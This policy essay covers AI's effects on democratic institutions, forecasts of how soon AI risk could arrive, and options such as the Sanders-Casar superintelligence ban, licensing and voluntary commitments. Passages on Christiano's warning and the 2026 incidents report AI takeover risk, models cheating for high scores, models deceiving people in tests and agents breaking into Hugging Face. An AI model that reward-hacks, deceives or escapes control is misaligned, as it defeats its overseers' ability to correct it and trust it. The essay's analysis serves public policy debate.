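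Cheap AI-written appeals would help that patient, and they might have ended Robodebt sooner. If even a tenth of the 433,000 people had appealed in the first year, their appeals would have overwhelmed the tribunal but also made the problem much harder for the government to ignore.

### Whether AI destroys institutions

The law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey make a much broader charge in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, calling current AI systems a "death sentence" for civic institutions. They argue that institutions such as courts, universities and the press work because people inside them build up expertise, argue about decisions, answer for them and adapt the rules over time. In their view, AI systems undermine all of this through their ordinary design, even when nobody misuses them. They say staff who hand work to AI lose their skills. Institutions make decisions without the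 disagreement that would have exposed mistakes or given someone a chance to object. People who consult a machine instead of a colleague lose the relationships that hold an institution together.

A 2025 study of Polish clinics provides some evidence for the claim about skills. Experienced doctors detected precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they began using AI, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial and other things may have changed, but a judge who relied on AI summaries could plausibly lose the habit of reading case files similarly. Robodebt fits the claim about decisions, because a caseworker who looked at the payslips would have seen the error.

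There is also evidence that AI can help people deliberate. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system that reads the opinions of a small group and drafts a statement its members might all accept. In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, published in Science in 2024, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The system's advantage is more in scale than in quality, because a government could never hire enough mediators for a whole country. However, the evidence comes from the company that built the system, and agreeing on a statement is easier than agreeing on a budget. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a handbook with many further proposals for AI-assisted deliberation, including tools that help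 people turn everyday experience into arguments officials will recognise.

AI may also help citizens check what politicians tell them. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, cites an experiment with about 3,000 people in which using AI to research political questions made participants more accurate and better at telling true information from false. An ordinary internet search produced similar gains. Page also describes Rosie, a program that Brazilian activists launched in 2016 to find and publish suspicious expense claims by members of parliament.

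Legislators can benefit in a similar way. Schneier on Security reports that about 20% of American state legislative staff were using AI by the end of 2024. A small office that can research and draft its own bill with AI depends less on lobbyists for the wording. But if party leaders supply the tool and decide what it recommends, the office becomes less independent than before.

These cases don't refute Hartzog and Silbey, who could reply that short experiments miss slow damage. But "death sentence" is too strong, because much of the harm depends on what an institution delegates to AI, not on AI itself. The Fair Work Commission is building an AI assistant to check workplace agreements for missing or doubtful clauses. Specialist staff will review what it flags, and a member of the commission will make the decision. That could still go wrong if the staff stop checking carefully, which is most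 likely in an overworked tribunal.

### AI's share in democratic decline

The usual figures on democratic decline come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg. Thousands of experts answer detailed questions about individual countries, such as whether the government obeys the courts, and a statistical model combines their answers into scores. By V-Dem's measures, almost 40% of the world's people live in countries that are becoming more autocratic and about 5% in countries that are becoming more democratic, according to the Carnegie Endowment paper.

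The decline began well before ChatGPT, but AI could still be making it faster. V-Dem's national scores are unlikely to show whether it is. Suppose a country's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was falling by 0.010 a year before 2023 and has fallen by 0.015 a year since. After four years the difference is 0.02, which is within V-Dem's margin of error for many countries. Even a clearly faster decline from 2023 could be due to inflation, wars or particular leaders. Democratic decline can also lead to more use of AI, since a ruler who is already weakening the courts has more reason to buy it for surveillance.

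Better evidence would resemble the comparison between prisoners and other litigants. If AI is weakening public consultation, agencies that accept anonymous online comments should change their decisions in response to fake campaigns more often than agencies that verify identities, and the gap should have widened since 2023. If AI is weakening courts, delays should grow most in the kinds of cases where chatbots can draft the filings, and judges should begin to decide more of those cases wrongly. Investigators could also trace individual decisions, as reporters tried to do in California, to find out whether officials would have voted differently without the false comments.

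Even the court figures show only that AI has probably increased the demand on courts. They don't show harm to democracy, which would come from slower or worse decisions, or from citizens who stop expecting a fair hearing. Researchers have lacked basic records for studying this because most institutions don't ask whether a document was written with AI. *Mopping up AI Slop* (Elachi, Kondilios and Bechara, 2026) reports that the Fair Work Commission has required people to disclose AI use since 20 October 2026. If people answer honestly, researchers will be able to compare AI-assisted claims with other claims on how long they take and how often they succeed.

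## Should this be treated as a near-term problem?

The Fair Work Commission's disclosure rule will need a year or more to produce useful comparisons, and much of the other evidence legislators would like doesn't exist yet, so they have to decide whether to act without it. For a government, a problem is near-term if it warrants binding public action within about one legislative term, regardless of when its worst effects would arrive. A town that expects a serious flood in ten years and needs eight years to build a levee has a near-term problem, because it must start building within two years.

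Whether to treat AI as a near-term problem depends on when serious harm could occur, how long protections take to build, and whether the government could undo early action that proved unnecessary. Most public argument is about the timing of harm, which is the hardest of the three to know.

### The latest date to start

If protections take three years to build, work has to begin at least three years before harm could arrive. Those three years might include one to pass a law, one to hire staff, and one to write and test the rules. This is optimistic compared with the EU's AI Act, which took more than five years.

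Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, made a fast forecast by extending the trend in Anthropic's figures on how its Claude models contribute to its research. He concluded that AI could plausibly do nearly all of that research by the end of 2027, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) If protection takes three years to prepare, work on it should have started by the end of 2024 to be ready by then, so a government that starts now is two years late.

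One slow forecast comes from Katja Grace and colleagues, who surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. If that happens in 2047, work on the problem could wait until 2044.

These forecasts are about different events. AI could take over one company's research while most workplaces changed very little. Neither forecast gives a date for harm. In the survey, the researchers' 50% date moved from 2047 to 2116 when the question was about fully automating every occupation instead of every task. An occupation is mostly a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap probably reflects how the questions were framed more than what the researchers expect from AI.

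The date by which an event has a 50% chance of happening is also a poor deadline for a safety measure, because a measure finished on that date would be late half the time. The same researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would do every task better than humans by 2027. Even on the slower forecasts, a government that wanted to be ready for that chance should have started in 2024.

| Forecast | Event | Date | Latest start |
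|---|---|---|---|
| Todd | AI does nearly all of Anthropic's research | End of 2027 | End of 2024 |
| Survey, 10% chance | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2027 | 2024 |
| Survey, 50% chance | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 | 2044 |
| Survey, 50% chance | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 2116 | 2113 |

The work is still worth starting after the deadline has passed. If it starts in January 2027, protection will be ready in January 2030, which leaves a gap of two years under the fast forecast. A government can narrow the gap by shortening *L* with quick, provisional measures, or by postponing *A*, which is the purpose of a pause in AI development.

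Whether to act early also depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do. Let *p* be the chance that serious harm arrives before a government that waits would be ready, *H* the size of that harm, *w* the share of it that early action would prevent, and *C* the unrecoverable losses from acting early. Acting early is worthwhile if *pwH* > *C*. If *w* is half, *H* has to be more than 20 times *C* when *p* is 10%, and more than 200 times *C* when *p* is 1%. A reporting rule that Congress can repeal has a very small *C*, so it may be worthwhile at either probability. A measure that permanently damaged a useful industry would need much stronger evidence.

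### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

These long lead times are the first argument for acting now. Waiting also makes action harder, because hospitals, banks and ministries build more of their work around AI each year and may let go of the people who could do it without AI. Norway had a stable democracy before it had oil money, and protections against concentrated AI wealth should likewise be easier to adopt before the wealth arrives.

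Two warnings from November 2026 suggest that *A* may be close. In one, METR found that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use AI models for free.

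The finding rests mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when it varied the method, and it got 1.4 when it included other developers' models. Infobae reports that METR also thinks the earlier growth may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speedup.

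METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the speedup. It saw no clear obstacle that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in that judgment, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the work. Employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR regards as very weak evidence.

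The finding is more credible because progress on other measures had already sped up. Epoch AI calculates that the best score on its index started to grow about 90% faster in April 2024. In a separate analysis of four measures, it finds strong evidence of acceleration in three but can't determine a precise growth rate.

The finding that the rate of improvement has doubled makes slow legislation riskier, because models improve more before a bill comes to a vote. To predict the date of a disaster from this finding, a forecaster would also have to assume that the acceleration will continue and that high benchmark scores lead to power over the real world.

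### Christiano's warning

The other warning came from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind modern chatbots and later led safety work at the US government's AI testing body. He now runs a research centre and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he described "a pretty severe risk even over the next 6-12 months" and confirmed that he meant AI taking over from or disempowering humanity. He said he was speaking as a private citizen, and put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%.

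His argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI will soon speed up AI research dramatically, as it has already done in mathematics.
2. At some point in that process, developers will produce systems they can't control, because models learn to cheat for high scores and no current remedy is reliable.
3. Developers will find it hard to slow down at that point, because their security is too weak to stop someone from stealing the models or the methods for making them.

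He therefore wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect their secrets. "I think they should stop that right now," he says in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

The comparison with mathematics is the weakest step in the argument. A computer can check a formal proof, but testing a new training method requires expensive experiments. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano accepts that machine learning is messier than mathematics and more limited by computing power, but thinks the money and attention it receives may make up for this. METR's evidence is consistent with a strong speedup, though a doubling is far from the explosion he fears.

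His argument about security is stronger and doesn't depend on the 10%. A company that can't guard its models may be unable to pause safely even if everyone eventually agrees it should.

The 10% is an informed judgment that nobody else can recalculate, and press reports have made it harder to interpret. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026) applies Christiano's "coin flip" to the next year or so. In the quoted remark, Christiano gave no date and was describing what would happen if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. Christiano's figure of "maybe 20 percent" within a year covers a broader event, in which misaligned AI disrupts a person's normal life in any of several ways, including collateral damage.

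Wilkins also objects that Christiano's seat on OpenAI's board undermines his warning. The seat may be a reason to ask what he is doing there, but it doesn't make the warning false. The AI researcher Gary Marcus disagrees with the warning itself. According to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, Marcus takes cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously but sees no credible near-term scenario in which humanity dies out. He and Christiano may disagree less than it seems, because a takeover needn't kill everyone.

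### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor gave the main case against urgency in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the building of useful products and the adoption of those products, and they expect adoption to take decades. Factories took roughly forty years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around it.

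Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Hundreds of American hospitals used a tool meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers tested it in 2021, it missed two thirds of the cases. Experiences like this make hospitals cautious, which gives regulators time. In a 2024 survey, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, though for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. People use AI more now, but many who have tried it probably still don't rely on it.

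In this view, a capable AI system isn't necessarily a powerful one, because people decide what it can access and can monitor it, limit its permissions and keep a person in charge of important steps. Those who hold this view therefore prefer resilience to restrictions on release.

Their argument works well for jobs, medicine and most of the economy. It works less well for the incidents of 2026, because OpenAI's agents didn't need anyone to adopt them before they broke into Hugging Face. Adoption is also fast inside an AI company, whose employees can use a new model as soon as it exists. If the main danger comes from inside these companies, slow adoption by customers offers little protection.

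Late median forecasts give a government some reason to wait, but the forecast dates have been moving closer. In Grace's survey, the date by which machines were given a 50% chance of doing every task better than humans moved from 2060 in the 2022 edition to 2047 a year later. Forecasters who follow AI closely have also been too cautious recently. thezvi notes that METR's team hadn't expected much acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

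### False alarms and present harms

Alarms about AI have often been wrong. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Ten years later, hospitals still need radiologists. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a language model far weaker than today's, because it feared misuse. It released the full model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

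These errors differed greatly in how much harm they could do. OpenAI reversed its decision in nine months with little harm to anyone. If medical schools had followed Hinton's advice, patients would have faced a shortage of radiologists for many years, because training one takes more than a decade. A poor record of predictions is a good reason to lower *p*, and an even better reason to prefer precautions that are easy to reverse.

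Another objection is that talk of catastrophe takes attention away from people AI already harms, such as the Dutch families falsely accused of fraud. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Headlines about existential risk made participants more worried about that risk but no less worried about bias, misinformation and other immediate harms. This is encouraging, but legislative time is more limited than public concern, and a committee that spends its year on superintelligence may never get to welfare algorithms.

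### Could emergency powers damage democracy?

A government that acts urgently will want emergency powers, which are dangerous in themselves. A president who can shut down an AI service because it threatens national security could use the same power against a company that offended him, or against a tool his opponents use to organise. Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney found that democracies were 75% more likely to erode during a state of emergency. This suggests that emergencies are useful to leaders who already want more power, though it doesn't prove that emergencies cause the erosion, since those leaders have a reason to declare them.

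Lawmakers have a mixed record of keeping emergency powers narrow, reviewable and temporary, the limits usually proposed in reply to concerns about them. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and every president since has renewed it. Congress had given itself the right to end an emergency without the president's consent, but a 1983 Supreme Court ruling removed that right. If the president vetoes an attempt to end one, Congress now needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override the veto. South Korea's parliament could end martial law with a simple majority, which is why its vote to do so in 2024 mattered.

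Expiry dates work better than a right to object. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 ended automatically after two years. But careful limits on a new power do little good if officials can use a broader old one. In Britain's case, ministers issued most lockdown rules under an older public health law with weaker limits.

The American government already has broad powers over AI, as it showed when it used export controls against Anthropic. A narrow AI law could therefore leave the president with less discretion than he has today, provided it replaced the older powers as they apply to AI.

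Such a law might let officials halt a particular system for 30 days if they gave their reasons in writing. A judge would review the order within days, and it would lapse unless the legislature voted to extend it. Officials could stop the system but not change its answers, read users' conversations or take it over for government use. These limits would hold only as long as judges and legislators were willing to enforce them, so the objection remains strongest in countries where democracy is already weak.

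### A ban, a licence or a promise

The most drastic American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September and introduced on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building an advanced system and get approval before deploying it.

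The bill's threshold for which AI it covers changed within three weeks. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that some existing models already meet that definition. The later version, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover AI that could disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the American government.

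The bill would separately ban systems with certain warning signs. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists systems' ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Even current models sometimes deceive people in tests, so the department would have to decide how much deception counts.

Under Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence, violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains as forced dissolution. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said in September that it was unlikely to pass. The Democratic majority in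 the new Congress may give it a hearing, but its sponsors would have to reintroduce it and then overcome a likely veto.

The bill makes most sense if AI progress is expected to be fast. By pausing development first, it postpones *A* while the department is still hiring. This approach relies on officials recognising a dangerous system in time, and on other countries also stopping or being too far behind to take advantage. The bill requires the government to seek international agreements, but the American pause wouldn't depend on them. Industry critics object to this because a country that pauses alone risks losing ground to its rivals.

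Licensing with outside testing is based on a more moderate forecast, in which there is still time to build a competent regulator. It also depends on tests that can find the danger, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A licence at release would miss much of what worries METR. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* attributes the acceleration at Anthropic to unreleased models, including three that finished training between July and October. Licensing would therefore have to cover a developer's internal use of its models.

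Voluntary commitments can begin within weeks, but they work only if developers notice danger, report it honestly and act against their commercial interests. Anthropic's record is a good test, because the company has let outsiders see more than most companies do. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

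The public version of the August report said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version said it was plausible that the speedup did exceed that factor. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

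ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions in METR's later report by arguing that the details could help other developers speed up too. That is a reasonable argument against publishing the evidence, but not against showing it to a regulator with a legal duty to keep it secret. Stoller's objection to letting developers write their own rules applies even to unusually open developers like Anthropic.

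| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Licensing with outside testing | Voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption about timing | Danger may arrive before a regulator is ready | There is time to build a regulator | Companies will act early enough themselves |
| Assumption about knowledge | Officials can recognise forbidden abilities | Tests can find the danger | Companies will report it honestly |
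| Start | Pause begins with the law, rules come later | Probably two or three years | Weeks |
| Cost if danger is distant | High | Moderate | Low |

### What the public supports

Americans generally favour more caution, but the size of the majority depends on the question. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 58% of respondents were more concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% were more concerned that it would go too far.

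In spring 2025, Gallup asked people whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. The first option got 80% and the second 9%. Because the question stated the tradeoff, this is better evidence of support for regulation than the AP-NORC finding that most people think AI has developed too fast. A person can think that without wanting any particular law.

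In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed Americans about superhuman AI. It found that 64% thought nobody should develop it until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The wording probably raised this figure, because few people want to build something dangerous before anyone has proved it safe. The figure also combines people who want a delay with people who want a permanent ban.

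The answers to these questions show that a legislator who votes for binding safety rules is unlikely to offend most voters. It doesn't follow that most voters want the Sanders and Casar bill, because none of the questions mentions 20-year prison sentences, a new federal department or the possibility that China continues while America pauses.

### Measures for both fast and slow forecasts

Some measures are worth taking whether powerful AI arrives in two years or twenty:

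- A duty to report incidents, including small escapes that injure nobody, would warn officials of a fast takeoff and help them deal with ordinary hacking if progress is slow.
- Legal access to developers' internal models and unredacted records would let officials find out which forecast is closer to the truth.
- Better security for model weights would make a later pause possible, and it would protect companies from ordinary theft in the meantime.
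- Practice in shutting systems down and working without them would help hospitals and banks in an AI emergency or in a plain software failure.
- More staff for public testing bodies would shorten *L* for every later rule.

These measures have unusually wide support. In late 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an article with several of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. The two groups still disagreed about how fast AI would advance, but they agreed that transparency, auditing and reporting are beneficial, and that governments should build the capacity to follow what the industry is doing.

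All of these measures could begin within one legislative term, and Congress could later repeal them or scale them back with little harm. That is enough to justify binding action now under the definition of a near-term problem. A general pause is harder to justify because it would do a lot of harm if the forecasters who expect slow AI progress are right.

Congress could reduce that difficulty by passing a law that imposes a pause only if a specified warning sign appears. Holden Karnofsky proposed "if-then commitments" of this kind in 2024. Legislators would do the slow work of drafting and negotiating in advance, and developers would lose nothing unless the sign appeared. Outsiders would have to be able to measure the sign. Anthropic set its own early warning threshold, and METR, an outside evaluator, could say only that crossing it was plausible.
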